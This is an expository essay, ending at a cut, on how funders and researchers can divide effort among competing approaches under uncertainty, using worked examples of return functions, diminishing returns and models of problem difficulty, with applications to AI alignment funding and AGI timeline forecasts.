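# How to divide research effort between approaches when it is uncertain which one is right

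## The problem and the terms needed to state it

People who do or fund research often have several approaches to a problem and can't tell in advance which one is right. They seldom have enough money or staff to pursue all of them fully, so they have to decide how much effort each one gets. Economists took up the question in the 1950s, when the US Air Force was running competing development projects side by side. Philosophers of science have since studied it under the name "the division of cognitive labor".

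An institute has ten researchers and one year to find a cure for an illness whose cause nobody knows. An *approach* is a line of research that the institute can put effort into. Approach A is to look for an antiviral drug, B is to look for a drug that calms the immune system, and C is to develop a gene therapy. An approach's *target* is the one state of the world in which it is the right approach. A's target is that a virus causes the illness, B's is that a misfiring immune system does, and C's is that a faulty gene does. The *target probability* is the chance that an approach's target is the true one, which the institute puts at 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The probabilities add up to 1 because exactly one target is true. Work on the other two approaches will produce no cure, however well people do it.

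The institute must decide how to divide its ten researchers among A, B and C. The best division depends on how much one more researcher on each would raise the chance of a cure, given the number already there. If moving one person from A to B would raise that chance, the current division is not the best one.

### What effort buys

Target probabilities alone cannot answer either question, because they leave out how much a researcher would achieve on an approach that is right. The *return function* gives the chance of success for each amount of effort spent on an approach, given that its target is true. Effort comes in small fixed units, here one researcher working for one year. Suppose all three approaches have the same return function, in which the first researcher adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the second adds 9, the third adds 8, and so on down to the tenth, who adds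 1. Two researchers on the right approach then have a 19% chance of success, and ten have a 55% chance.

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, used the term "return function" a little differently. His curve gives the overall chance that a method delivers an answer when a given number of people work on it, and it levels off at the method's "intrinsic prospects", its chance of success with unlimited labor. The curve already includes doubt about whether the method suits the problem. Keeping that doubt separate is more convenient, since a new blood test that points to a virus changes only the target probabilities, while a better laboratory changes only the return functions. Multiplying the target probability by the return function gives Kitcher's overall chance, so ten researchers on B have a 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 chance of finding a cure.

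That product is an *expected value*, an average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a cure counts as 1 and failure as 0, the expected value of a plan is its chance of producing a cure. Because only one target can be true, no two approaches can both succeed, so the institute can add its chances through A, B and C without double counting. Kitcher makes the same simplification for two rival methods, and reports that dropping it lengthens the algebra without changing the qualitative conclusions. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, instead assumes that each approach is valid or flawed independently of the rest, so several may work, or none. The institute's numbers leave out the possibility that all three approaches are flawed, which a real institute would have to consider.

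The falling gains of 10, 9 and 8 points are a case of *diminishing returns*: each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. The standard examples come from farming. EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Diminishing returns (economics)* uses rain, which helps a dry field a great deal at first but drowns the crop past a certain level. The usual explanation for research is that people take the easiest gains first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes this view as mainstream though not universally accepted. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* provides some direct evidence. It followed 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that concentrating money on an elite generally produced diminishing returns, in both papers and scientific impact. However, that study is about money per researcher, while the institute's question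 is about researchers per approach.

The return from each added worker can rise before it falls. Kitcher also considers methods whose chance of success rises slowly until a critical mass of workers has gathered, then quickly, then slowly again.

Confusing marginal return with average return causes the most trouble in practice. The *marginal return* is what one more unit of effort adds, and the average return is the total so far divided by the number of units. Suppose six researchers are working on A. If a virus is the cause, they have a 45% chance of success, an average of 7.5 points each, but a seventh researcher would add only 4. B is therefore the better choice for a new researcher deciding between joining them and starting alone on B, even though B's target is only half as likely to be the cause. Joining A would add 0.6 × 4, or 2.4 points, while starting B would add 0.3 × 10, or 3 points.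 Using A's average return would wrongly favor A, because 0.6 × 7.5 is 4.5 points.

Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to distrust averages. Research that nobody does now will probably get done later, so the value of doing it now is how much further along it puts the field at each future date. The average value of all the research in a field would be the right figure only if work left undone today could never be done.

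### Work on the likeliest, or spread evenly?

As a rule of thumb, the institute could put everybody on the most likely approach, or it could divide people about equally among the approaches, which for ten people means something like four, three and three. The table gives the chance of a cure under these and two other divisions, for three return functions. With constant returns, each researcher on the right approach adds 5 points, however many are there already. With slowly falling returns, successive researchers add 10, 9, 8 and so on, as above. With steeply falling returns, the first researcher adds 40 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before.

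| Researchers on A / B / C | Constant returns | Slowly falling returns | Steeply falling returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 / 0 | **30%** | 33% | 48% |
| 7 / 3 / 0 | 25.5% | **37.5%** | 69% |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 20.5% | 34% | **73.5%** |
| 4 / 3 / 3 | 18% | 31% | 73% |

The figures in bold are the best any of the 66 possible divisions can reach. With steeply falling returns, a division of four, four and two does equally well.

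With constant returns, the first rule is right. Each researcher on A adds 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, and each researcher on B adds 1.5, however many people are already there. Psychologists have studied the same situation in experiments with two buttons, one of which pays out on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. These odds don't change with use, so the best strategy is to always press the better button, which wins 70% of the time. Pressing each button in proportion to its odds, a habit called probability matching, wins only 58%, according to *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*.

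Each researcher added to an approach contributes less than the one before. When returns fall slowly, the tenth researcher on A adds 0.6 of a point but would add 3 points as the first on B, so putting everyone on A is wasteful. The even split is worse still, because it puts a third person on C for a gain of 0.8 of a point when that person could have added 3.6 as the fifth on A. The best division in this case leaves C empty. If returns fall steeply instead, the best division puts two people on C, and the even split comes within half a point of it. How far to spread researchers depends on how fast returns fall compared with how far apart the target probabilities are, and neither rule takes account of how fast returns fall.

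Covering more possibilities, a common reason for spreading researchers across approaches, is valuable only so far as it raises the overall chance of success, and judging whether it does requires the return functions. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) gives an example with two mutually exclusive theories about the structure of DNA, whose chances of success are 70% and 30%. If every scientist picks the better theory, there is a 30% risk that nobody finds the structure. That risk alone does not show that anyone should switch. In the constant-returns column of the table, the institute does best by accepting a 40% risk that all ten researchers are working on the wrong cause, because moving any of them to B would lose 3 points and gain only 1.5.

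When returns diminish, following the likeliest approach has another defect, which Kitcher illustrates with an invented example from the history of chemistry. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the old phlogiston theory of combustion to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that swaps the two numbers. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, the whole profession changes sides because of a two-point shift, and one theory has nobody working on it both before and after. Kitcher calls such a community badly run. With constant returns it would lose almost nothing by this, since the theories are almost equally well supported, but with diminishing returns it loses much more.

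### Who has to decide

The problem is plainest for funders, because they divide a fixed total. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that in 1942 the US government backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge, one of the favorites in December 1941, had lost its production plant by November 1942. If the government had funded only the method that looked most likely to work, its success would have depended on lucky timing.

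Scherer also retells the economist Richard Nelson's numerical example of this choice, in which an air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and has a 0.4 chance of revealing a good design. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million, and finishing a poor one costs another $100 million. With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected wait is 58 months. With two, these fall to $88 million and 50.8 months, because at least one design is more likely to be good. Further prototypes still save time, but they raise the expected cost. Nelson (1959) argues in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* that the case for parallel development is clearest when the advance sought is large, when nobody is sure which alternative is best, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

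In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) asked what portfolio of work the field should want and how uncertainty affects the answer, and framed the question without answering it. Funders now face this question. The Alignment Project, run by a UK government body, has £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It chose its first 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Mia Glaese of OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, said in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". That is a reason to fund several approaches, but it does not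 settle how much each should get.

The same problem arises within hours when AI systems do research. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its staff set groups of AI agents to work on a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The staff gave some groups versions of the question that called for proving that the flow stays smooth, and gave others versions that called for disproving it. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After the agents solved a related, easier problem, the staff reassigned agents from other famous problems to this one. A group of about 10,000 agents produced a disproof about 88 hours after the start.

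In *PrimeScientist*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) have software rather than people decide the split, because research agents can propose more directions than the available resources allow them to pursue. Their system keeps a tree of competing research plans and chooses which to test next based on the results so far and the remaining budget. The budget is measured in tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. On 12 AI research tasks, the system scored 10.3% higher on average than AutoResearch, a simpler system that always builds on its current best line of work, and it used 50.6% fewer attempts within the same budget.

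Unlike all of these, a scientific community has nobody in charge. Kitcher describes chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule and have two methods, X-ray crystallography and building models by guesswork. Each chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so they all rationally choose it, and "they are still working on the problem." That choice is sensible for a chemist who hopes to make the discovery personally, but those who mainly want somebody to make it should be willing to let a few of the group build models, and to be among those few.

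The best way for a single researcher to spend a year therefore depends on where everybody else is working. With the institute's target probabilities and slowly falling returns, a year is worth 6 points on A, 3 on B and 1 on C if nobody else is working on the illness, so A is the best choice. If eight colleagues are already on A, a year there is worth only 1.2 points, and B is the best choice at 3. Even C, the gene therapy, which has a one in ten chance of being the right idea, is then worth nearly as much as A.

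## What the first unit of effort is worth

Suppose the institute hires its first researcher before anyone else has started work on the illness. If p is an approach's target probability and f(x) is its return function for x units of effort, the overall chance that the approach yields a cure is p × f(x). With no researchers there is no chance of a cure, so f(0) is 0, and the first researcher raises the overall chance by p × f(1). For approach A, that is 0.6 × 10, or 6 percentage points.

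Money can be added in smaller amounts than one researcher at a time, and for small amounts of effort it is easier to work with the slope of the return function. The slope at zero effort, f′(0), is the rate at which the chance of success rises as work begins. The *first-unit value* of an approach is p × f′(0).

The formula overestimates the value of a whole researcher, because returns start to fall before the end of the first year. The institute's slowly falling returns all lie on the curve 10.5x − x²/2. Its slope at zero is 10.5 points per researcher, while the first researcher adds 10, so the error is 5%. The steeply falling returns lie on the curve 80 × (1 − 2^(−x)). Its slope at zero is about 55, while the first researcher adds 40, so the formula is nearly 40% too high. A funder whose returns fall that fast should use smaller units, or calculate p × f(1) instead of using the slope.

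The slope is a judgement about research, unlike the target probability, which is about the illness. Two doctors may agree that a virus probably causes the illness and still disagree about A, because one of them thinks nobody can find an antiviral with present methods.

Because the factors multiply, fast early progress can make up for an unlikely target. Gene therapy would match the antiviral search as a first project if its first researcher added 60 points instead of 10.

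The slope should also count only the difference the extra work makes, which Cotton-Barratt measures against what would happen without it. If another laboratory will test the same antivirals next year, the institute's first researcher brings a cure forward by a year at most, which is worth less than the cure itself.

An approach isn't always a poor choice just because the first unit of effort is worth little. When progress needs a critical mass of workers, as in some of Kitcher's examples, one person may achieve almost nothing even though a team of twenty would be well worth funding.

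### When the problem may have no solution

The same multiplication applies when a problem may not be solvable at all. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt's post for the Global Priorities Project, models problems that will be solved after an unknown amount of work. When a reader asked how long one should expect to practice the levitation spell from the Harry Potter books before it works, Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model assumes success is possible. If the probability that a problem can be solved is p, then working on it is worth "exactly p times" what it would be worth if the problem were known to be solvable.

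The average value of work on a problem is exactly proportional to the probability p that the problem is solvable. If the problem is solvable, the work has some value V, and otherwise it has none, so the average is p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = p × V. Work on an approach with a false target also has no value, so the same rule applies to the institute. The rule holds for any amount of work, including a ten-year program, while the first-unit value applies only at the start.

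A lower p reduces a project's expected benefit but not its cost. Suppose a project costs £2 million and would bring benefits of £10 million if the problem is solvable. If the problem is certain to be solvable, the net gain is £8 million. If p, the probability that it is solvable, is 0.25, the expected benefit falls to £2.5 million and the expected net gain to £0.5 million, far less than a quarter of £8 million. This matters to a funder who is deciding whether to spend the money at all, but not to one who will spend a fixed budget anyway and only has to divide it.

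People can also stop early, which saves some of the effort. One commenter on the post imagined an engineer competing for a prize to design a bridge under harsh constraints. The engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that such a bridge is possible, and would lower that to below 10% after a period of failed work. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, a fall from 25% to 10% implies that the work had a two in three chance of succeeding if the bridge was possible, so an hour of failed sketching should barely change the estimate. Cotton-Barratt advised leaving most of this aside, making the best present estimate of p, and using that for today's decision.

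### What it would be worth to know in advance

The institute's first researcher would do better knowing the cause of the illness. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a limit on how much better. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and "prosaic" AI is Christiano's term for advanced AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. A common objection to starting on alignment early is that nobody knows the details of the future systems. Christiano replied that even if each possible set of details called for a completely different approach, knowing the details in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/(the probability of the most likely possibility).

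For the institute, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A researcher who doesn't know the cause should start on A, which adds 6 points in expectation, while one who knows it starts on the right approach and adds 10.

A reader thought Christiano had the formula backwards and that it should use the *least* likely possibility. The reader was picturing a group that works on every approach at once and gives each a share of effort equal to its target probability, a *proportional split*. When the group learns which approach is right, it moves everybody to that one. The less likely that approach seemed beforehand, the fewer people were already on it and the more have to move. The table applies this to the institute's ten researchers, using the slowly falling returns in its last column.

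| True cause | Probability | Researchers on the right approach, before and after | Gain in researchers | Gain in the chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | 0.6 | 6, then 10 | 1.67 times | 1.22 times (45% to 55%) |
| Immune system | 0.3 | 3, then 10 | 3.33 times | 2.04 times (27% to 55%) |
| Faulty gene | 0.1 | 1, then 10 | 10 times | 5.5 times (10% to 55%) |

On average, the number of researchers on the right approach grows by a factor of 3, since 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.3 × 3.33 + 0.1 × 10 = 3. An approach with probability p grows by a factor of 1/p if it is the right one, so it contributes p × 1/p = 1 to the average. Under a proportional split, the average growth factor therefore equals the number of approaches, whatever their probabilities.

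Christiano replied that he meant the first marginal unit of effort, which would go to the most likely possibility. The reader saw the point, but added that a group would still spread out to reduce its risk. Both had the arithmetic right, but Christiano was asking how much one more researcher loses by not knowing which approach is right, while the reader was asking how much more effort a whole group would put into the right approach if it knew.

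The reader's average also needs some care because it is an average of ratios. A tenfold gain raises it a lot, but the gain is tenfold only because the group had one person on gene therapy. An alternative is to compare the average number of researchers on the right approach before and after the truth comes out. For the proportional split, this number rises from 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 to 10, a factor of 2.17. That is still above the factor of 1.67 for putting all ten on A, which starts from a higher average of 6.

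The chance of a cure rises by a smaller factor. Under the proportional split, it goes from 36.1% before to 55% after, or 1.52 times as high. Extra researchers on the right approach help less and less, so having too few of them lowers the chance of a cure by a smaller proportion than it lowers the headcount.

### Where the limit holds

Christiano's limit applies to expected impact. He conceded that someone unlucky might have far less actual impact than if they had known what to work on. With one researcher on A, there is a 40% chance that the year contributes nothing, a loss that no finite factor can describe. The figure of 1.67 averages this case with the 60% chance that knowing the cause would have changed nothing.

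The limit also assumes that a first unit of effort would achieve the same on every approach if that approach's target were true. Suppose gene therapy is easier than the others, so its first researcher would add 40 points instead of 10. The first-unit values are then 6, 3 and 4. Someone who doesn't know the cause still chooses A and gets 6. Someone who will learn the cause before choosing can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 40, or 13, which is 2.17 times as much. In general, the factor is the sum of the first-unit values divided by the largest. This reduces to Christiano's formula when returns are equal. The factor can be higher when they are unequal, but it can't exceed the number of approaches, here three, because the largest of three values is at least a third of their sum.

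Earlier work can make returns unequal even when the approaches started out alike. Suppose six, three and one researchers already work on A, B and C, and will stay there. An eleventh would add 4 points on A, 7 on B or 9 on C if that approach's target is the true one. Multiplying by the target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives expected gains of 2.4, 2.1 and 0.9. A newcomer who will learn the cause before choosing can expect to add the sum of these, 5.4 points, compared with 2.4 for one who must choose without knowing and picks A. Knowing the cause therefore multiplies the newcomer's expected gain by 2.25, which is more than it did for the first researcher, because the most likely approach is now the most crowded.

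"Speedup" can mean a higher chance of success for the same effort, or less effort for the same chance. Ten researchers who all work on A have a 33% chance of finding a cure. If they knew the cause, they would have a 55% chance, which is 1.67 times as high, as the formula predicts. But four researchers who knew the cause would have a 34% chance, so knowing it reduces the labor needed by a factor of about 2.5. The two measures agree only when the amount of effort is so small that returns have not begun to fall, so Christiano's limit is reliable as a claim about speed only in that range.

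The limit overstates the case for waiting in one respect, because it assumes that work on the wrong approach is worthless. If some of that work is still useful, knowing which approach is right is less valuable.

### Starting before the details are clear

The people Christiano was answering think that research on a future technology is pointless until its details are known. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has made a similar argument about AI. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, given while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", because in his view nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. He compared the problem to making jet airliners safe, which took decades of careful engineering.

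The strength of this argument depends on p. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs its own approach to safety, a first unit of research today is worth a quarter of what it would be worth if everyone knew the design. That is a serious reduction, but the research may well still be worth doing. With 5,000 equally likely designs, the fraction falls to one five-thousandth. Even with constant returns, it would take 5,000 researcher-years today to match one researcher-year after the design is known, and almost any other use of the time would be better.

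The number of possibilities can be misleading, though, because the formula uses only the probability of the most likely one. Estimating the factor therefore requires knowing how uncertain each detail is, not just how many there are. Ten independent yes-or-no details make 1,024 combinations. If each detail is a coin flip, the factor is 1,024. If each has one answer that is 90% likely, the most likely combination has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and the factor is below 3.

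Christiano thought the details most likely to matter were large-scale choices of architecture, the overall design of a system, and that there were relatively few of these to consider. Ten years later, people are still arguing about such choices. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of a company that has raised $1.03 billion to build "world models", systems that predict the results of an action and use those predictions to plan, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He sees them as an alternative to the large language models that most of the industry is building, but allows that better language models could also be a path, though a slow one. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says many people in AI believe they already have the right paradigm and only need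 to scale it up, while he expects that a few conceptual breakthroughs are still missing.

If someone gives language models a probability of 0.5, world models 0.3, and a design that nobody has thought of yet 0.2, the limit is 2, which is far too small to make early work pointless. But nobody can assign a researcher to a design that nobody has thought of, so the p in Christiano's formula has to be the probability of an approach people can already work on. A skeptic who puts 0.9 on an unforeseen design has at most 0.1 left for everything else, so the factor is at least 10.

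That seems a better defense of waiting than any long list of details, and it would fit LeCun's remark that there is no good design yet. It fits less well with the rest of the interview, where he describes how he would make such systems safe by hard-wiring objectives into them so that they cannot produce an output that breaks the rules. That is already an approach to safety for one particular kind of design.

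In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote about existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought it quite plausible that specific research on such a risk was worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later. If the only danger were choosing the wrong approach, the likeliest approach would need to have a probability below 0.1 of being right. But Ord's figure also covers other losses, because the research might concern the wrong risk, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it easier.

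Several moderate doubts of this kind can combine into a large discount. Research might have a 0.5 chance of addressing the right risk and a 0.5 chance of taking the right approach to it. It might then keep 60% of its value after allowing for what others would have done, and 60% of that after allowing for better tools. The product is 0.09, just under Ord's tenth. Only the first two numbers are target probabilities, and together they reduce the value by a factor of 4. The other two reduce the return to working now, and Christiano's limit does not cover them. Ord could therefore be right about the tenth even if there are only a few possible approaches.

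A small factor also does not settle whether to start now. If the institute can save a researcher's salary until the cause is clear, the money will buy 10 points later instead of 6 today. Waiting is then better unless there is more than a 40% chance that the later work will come too late to matter. The institute cannot save the time of researchers already on staff, however. If they do not work on the illness this year, the institute gives up 6 points for the first of them and gets only whatever that person does instead.

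## Choosing a model of how returns diminish

Calculating a first-unit value requires the slope of a return function, and the institute's return functions so far were invented. A real funder has to choose one, often without knowing whether a cure would take ten researcher-years or ten thousand. Uncertainty that wide is enough by itself to make returns diminish.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

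Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project post starts from a deliberately simple model. Every problem has a *difficulty*, the fixed total effort needed to solve it completely, and any smaller total achieves nothing. If the institute knew that finding a cure had a difficulty of 100 researcher-years, its return function would be a single step. The first 99 years would be worth nothing without the hundredth, and returns would not diminish.

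Now suppose the institute knows only that the difficulty lies between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, and thinks each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain it. The range contains about ten doublings, so each one brings a 10% chance of success. The first, from 10 to 20, takes ten researcher-years, so each year adds 1 percentage point. The second, from 20 to 40, takes twenty, so each year adds half a point. The last takes about 5,000, so each year adds 0.002 of a point. Returns fall only because the same 10% is spread over more and more years, and the later researchers may be just as able as the first.

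Returns diminish in this way when people don't know even the order of magnitude of a problem's difficulty, as with building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but people can estimate the cost fairly well. If the difficulty were instead equally likely to be any whole number of years from 10 to 10,000, each year of work in that range would add the same 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success, so returns would be constant.

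Cotton-Barratt's rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing the difficulty. The institute's case narrowly fails, because its range consists of three tenfold stretches with a one in three chance each. It would pass if the upper limit were about 21,500 instead of 10,000. The 30% threshold is adjustable, so the failure matters little.

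### The box model

To turn the doublings into a formula, plot the probability of each difficulty on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same width. Equal chances for every doubling make a flat-topped box. Let L be the lowest plausible difficulty and H the highest. The box is ln(H/L) wide, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the chance of success by a total effort z is the share of the box to the left of z:

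chance of success by z = ln(z/L) / ln(H/L)

The slope of this curve is the marginal chance, the chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem:

marginal chance at z = 1 / (z · ln(H/L))

For the institute, ln(H/L) is ln(1,000), or 6.91. The chance of a cure within 100 researcher-years is 2.30/6.91, or one third. The next researcher-year adds 1/(100 × 6.91), or about 0.00145, to that chance.

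That is the value of the 101st year as judged at the start. It allows for the one in three chance that somebody has found the cure by then, in which case the extra year adds nothing. If 100 years have passed and all of them failed, the part of the box below 100 is gone and the rest has to be scaled up to fill the gap:

marginal chance after failure up to z = 1 / (z · ln(H/z))

This gives 1/(100 × 4.61), or about 0.0022. A funder drawing up a long plan in advance should use 0.00145, and one looking at a problem that is still unsolved after 100 years should use 0.0022.

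The last formula gives odd results near the top of the box. The chance of success per year of work falls until total effort reaches about 3,700 years and then rises, because the formula treats the problem as certain to be solved by the upper limit of 10,000 years. After 9,000 years of failure, the next year would be nearly four times as likely to bring success as a year at the low point. A funder in that position should probably doubt the upper limit rather than become more optimistic.

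Real beliefs would look more like a smooth hump than a box. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, the box is never wrong by much more than a factor of 2 over the central range. The error is largest at the edges, where the hump tapers off but the box drops abruptly to zero.

Even a crude box is better than a single best guess. Suppose a group's best guess is that a problem will take 1,000 researcher-years. Others will supply 900, and the group can add 200. Taken literally, the guess means the group is certain to make the difference. With a box from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, its chance of doing so is ln(1,100/900)/ln(1,000), or about 3%. The essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives this formula and recommends "moderate fatalism", meaning that a group should expect not to make the difference, though the small chance may still justify the work. The box can also be more encouraging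 than the best guess. If that guess were 5,000 researcher-years, the group's 200 would look useless, but the box would still give it a 3% chance.

A field of problems can also produce logarithmic returns, even without any uncertainty. Suppose there are as many problems with difficulties between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, that harder problems are no more valuable, and that people solve the easiest first. The second batch is worth about as much as the first but takes ten times as much work. Cotton-Barratt also tried a field of 200 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them at once. As total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. With only 100 problems, they fell by a factor of 1.4, because few problems remained and each got more of the effort.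 The logarithmic approximation is least reliable at the beginning and end of a field.

### When there is no upper limit

For some problems, nobody can name a plausible upper limit on the difficulty. The usual alternative is a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high difficulties. If a total effort of z has failed, the chance that the next unit succeeds is α/z, where α sets how thin the tail is. If α is high, the solution will probably not take much more effort.

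There are two main arguments for this form. The first is that someone with no idea of a problem's scale should hold the same beliefs whether they count effort in hours or in centuries. Power laws, the family that includes the Pareto distribution, have this property. The second comes from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which models how long it will be before researchers can see a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. Suppose every year of work has the same unknown chance of success. Each failed year is evidence that the chance is low, so the estimated chance for the next year keeps falling, eventually in proportion to 1/z.

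The box and the Pareto model agree closely at first. After the institute has failed for 100 years, setting α to 0.217 makes both give a 0.0022 chance of a cure in the next year. The table shows the chance of a cure under each by various later totals of years worked.

| Total researcher-years | Box model | Pareto model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% |

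The choice of model hardly matters when hiring the next few researchers, but does a great deal when planning a program many times larger than everything done so far. Cotton-Barratt prefers the box because people probably find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value of α.

The long tail also affects timing. *New Paper*, an announcement of Fallenstein and Mennen's work by the AI safety institute MIRI, concludes that a Pareto distribution justifies more emphasis on short-term strategies than a normal distribution with the same median. The long tail puts some of the probability very late, but much of the rest falls early.

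### The first unit on an untouched approach

Both models put z in the denominator of the marginal chance, so the marginal chance grows without limit as z approaches zero. This causes trouble when nobody has worked on an approach. The first-unit value, p × f′(0), is infinite for every approach whose target has any probability, so every such approach seems to deserve some effort.

Suppose one approach is certain to be right and has had one researcher-year of work, while another has a one in a million chance of being right. Under pure logarithmic returns, the second is the better place for more effort until it has had a millionth of a researcher-year, or about seven seconds, which is too short to find a cure. In the box model, effort below L has no chance of success, so the slope at zero is zero. The infinite slope comes only from applying the logarithmic formula outside the box.

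The repair is to start counting from some positive amount of effort, a, instead of from zero. If a units have already failed and the institute adds x more, the total is a + x, and the box model gives

chance of success from x new units = ln(1 + x/a) / ln(H/a)

The slope at zero is now finite and equals 1/(a · ln(H/a)). With a at 100 and H at 10,000, it is 0.0022, as before. Returns are nearly constant while x is much smaller than a. The slope has halved by the time x equals a, and once x is much larger than a, each doubling of x adds nearly the same amount.

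In this derivation, a stands for relevant work already done. Davidson ran into the same problem when forecasting AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an Open Philanthropy report. One version of the forecast gives every 1% increase in total researcher-years the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Going from zero researcher-years to one is an infinite percentage increase, so success would seem certain in the first year. Davidson replies in a note that people had already done a little relevant work before 1956, when the count begins.

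A second version of the forecast counts computing power, starting from the amount that one dollar bought in 1956. Davidson assumes that this amount was too small to produce AGI. Making it a hundred times larger or smaller changes the forecast little, because the computing power used in AI training runs has grown enormously since.

The choice of a can determine whether a new approach is worth starting. Suppose ten researchers are working on A and nobody on B or C (gene therapy), and a is the same for all three. If a is 5 researcher-years, the slope for A is proportional to 0.6/15, or 0.04, and the slope for C to 0.1/5, or 0.02, so the next researcher should not start on gene therapy. If a is 1, the figures are 0.055 and 0.1, and gene therapy is a better choice than A. An institute therefore can't decide whether to begin gene therapy without knowing whether earlier work on it is worth one researcher-year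 or five.

Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from its record so far, goes wrong in the same place. If every year of AI research since 1956 counts as one trial, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten. Davidson instead chooses a modest first-year chance, 1/N, and gives the chance after n failed years as 1/(N + n/v), where v sets how slowly failure lowers the estimate. With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance is 1/300 at the start and 1/400 after a century of failure. This is the Pareto formula α/z with a head start, where α is v and a is v × N. A person who finds it hard to estimate a could therefore choose a first-year chance and calculate a from that and v.

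### Searches with a known success rate, and work in stages

Some research consists of many similar attempts, such as testing compounds from a large library in which a known share are effective. If each unit of effort has the same independent chance of success, returns are saturating. The chance of success after x units is 1 − e^(−kx), and the slope at zero is k. If k is 0.1 per year, the first year adds 9.5 percentage points, the second adds 8.6, and ten years give a 63% chance of success. The institute's steeply falling returns have the same shape but level off at 80% instead of 100%.

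Under this model, if the first year of work fails, the second has the same 9.5% chance of success that the first had. Before work starts, the second year is worth less than the first only because the first may succeed. Assuming a constant chance is right for a library whose success rate people know from long experience, but wrong for a problem of unknown difficulty. Davidson thinks 1/300 is a reasonable chance of AGI in the first year of research, but too high after 10,000 years of failure.

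Other research has to happen in stages. The institute might need to breed an animal that gets the illness before it can test any drugs. If each of two stages is a search with the same rate k, and the second can't begin until the first succeeds, the overall chance of success is 1 − (1 + kx)e^(−kx). Returns are then S-shaped. With k at 0.1, the first year adds only 0.5 percentage points, while the tenth and eleventh years, the most productive, add 3.7 each.

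The marginal return at zero effort is zero here, so a funder should judge such an approach by the average return of a whole program, even though using averages is usually risky. The average is highest at about 18 researcher-years, which give a 54% chance of success, or 3 percentage points per researcher-year.

The table collects the formulas. In it, x is new effort, a is earlier effort that failed, and H is the highest plausible difficulty.

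| Model | Chance of success from x new units | Slope at zero | Research it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (logarithmic) | ln(1 + x/a) / ln(H/a) | 1/(a · ln(H/a)) | A question of unknown difficulty with a plausible upper limit |
| Pareto | 1 − (1 + x/a)^(−α) | α/a | A question of unknown difficulty with no upper limit |
| Saturating | 1 − e^(−kx) | k | Repeated tries with a known success rate |
| S-shaped, two stages | 1 − (1 + kx)e^(−kx) | 0 | Building a tool, then using it |

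Davidson examined how much the choice of model matters when forecasting AGI. A model in which several steps had to happen in order gave a much lower chance of success per year at first than a single-stage model. Within a few decades the two agreed to within a factor of 2, because by then only one step might remain. Davidson argues that other reasonable curves would also change the forecast by less than a factor of 2, provided they start from the same view of how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure.

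That is reassuring for a field with decades of work behind it, but much less so for an approach nobody has tried, where the slope can be anything from zero upwards. The choice of model matters most for untried approaches, because people have the least evidence there about how returns diminish.

### Where the logarithmic model fails

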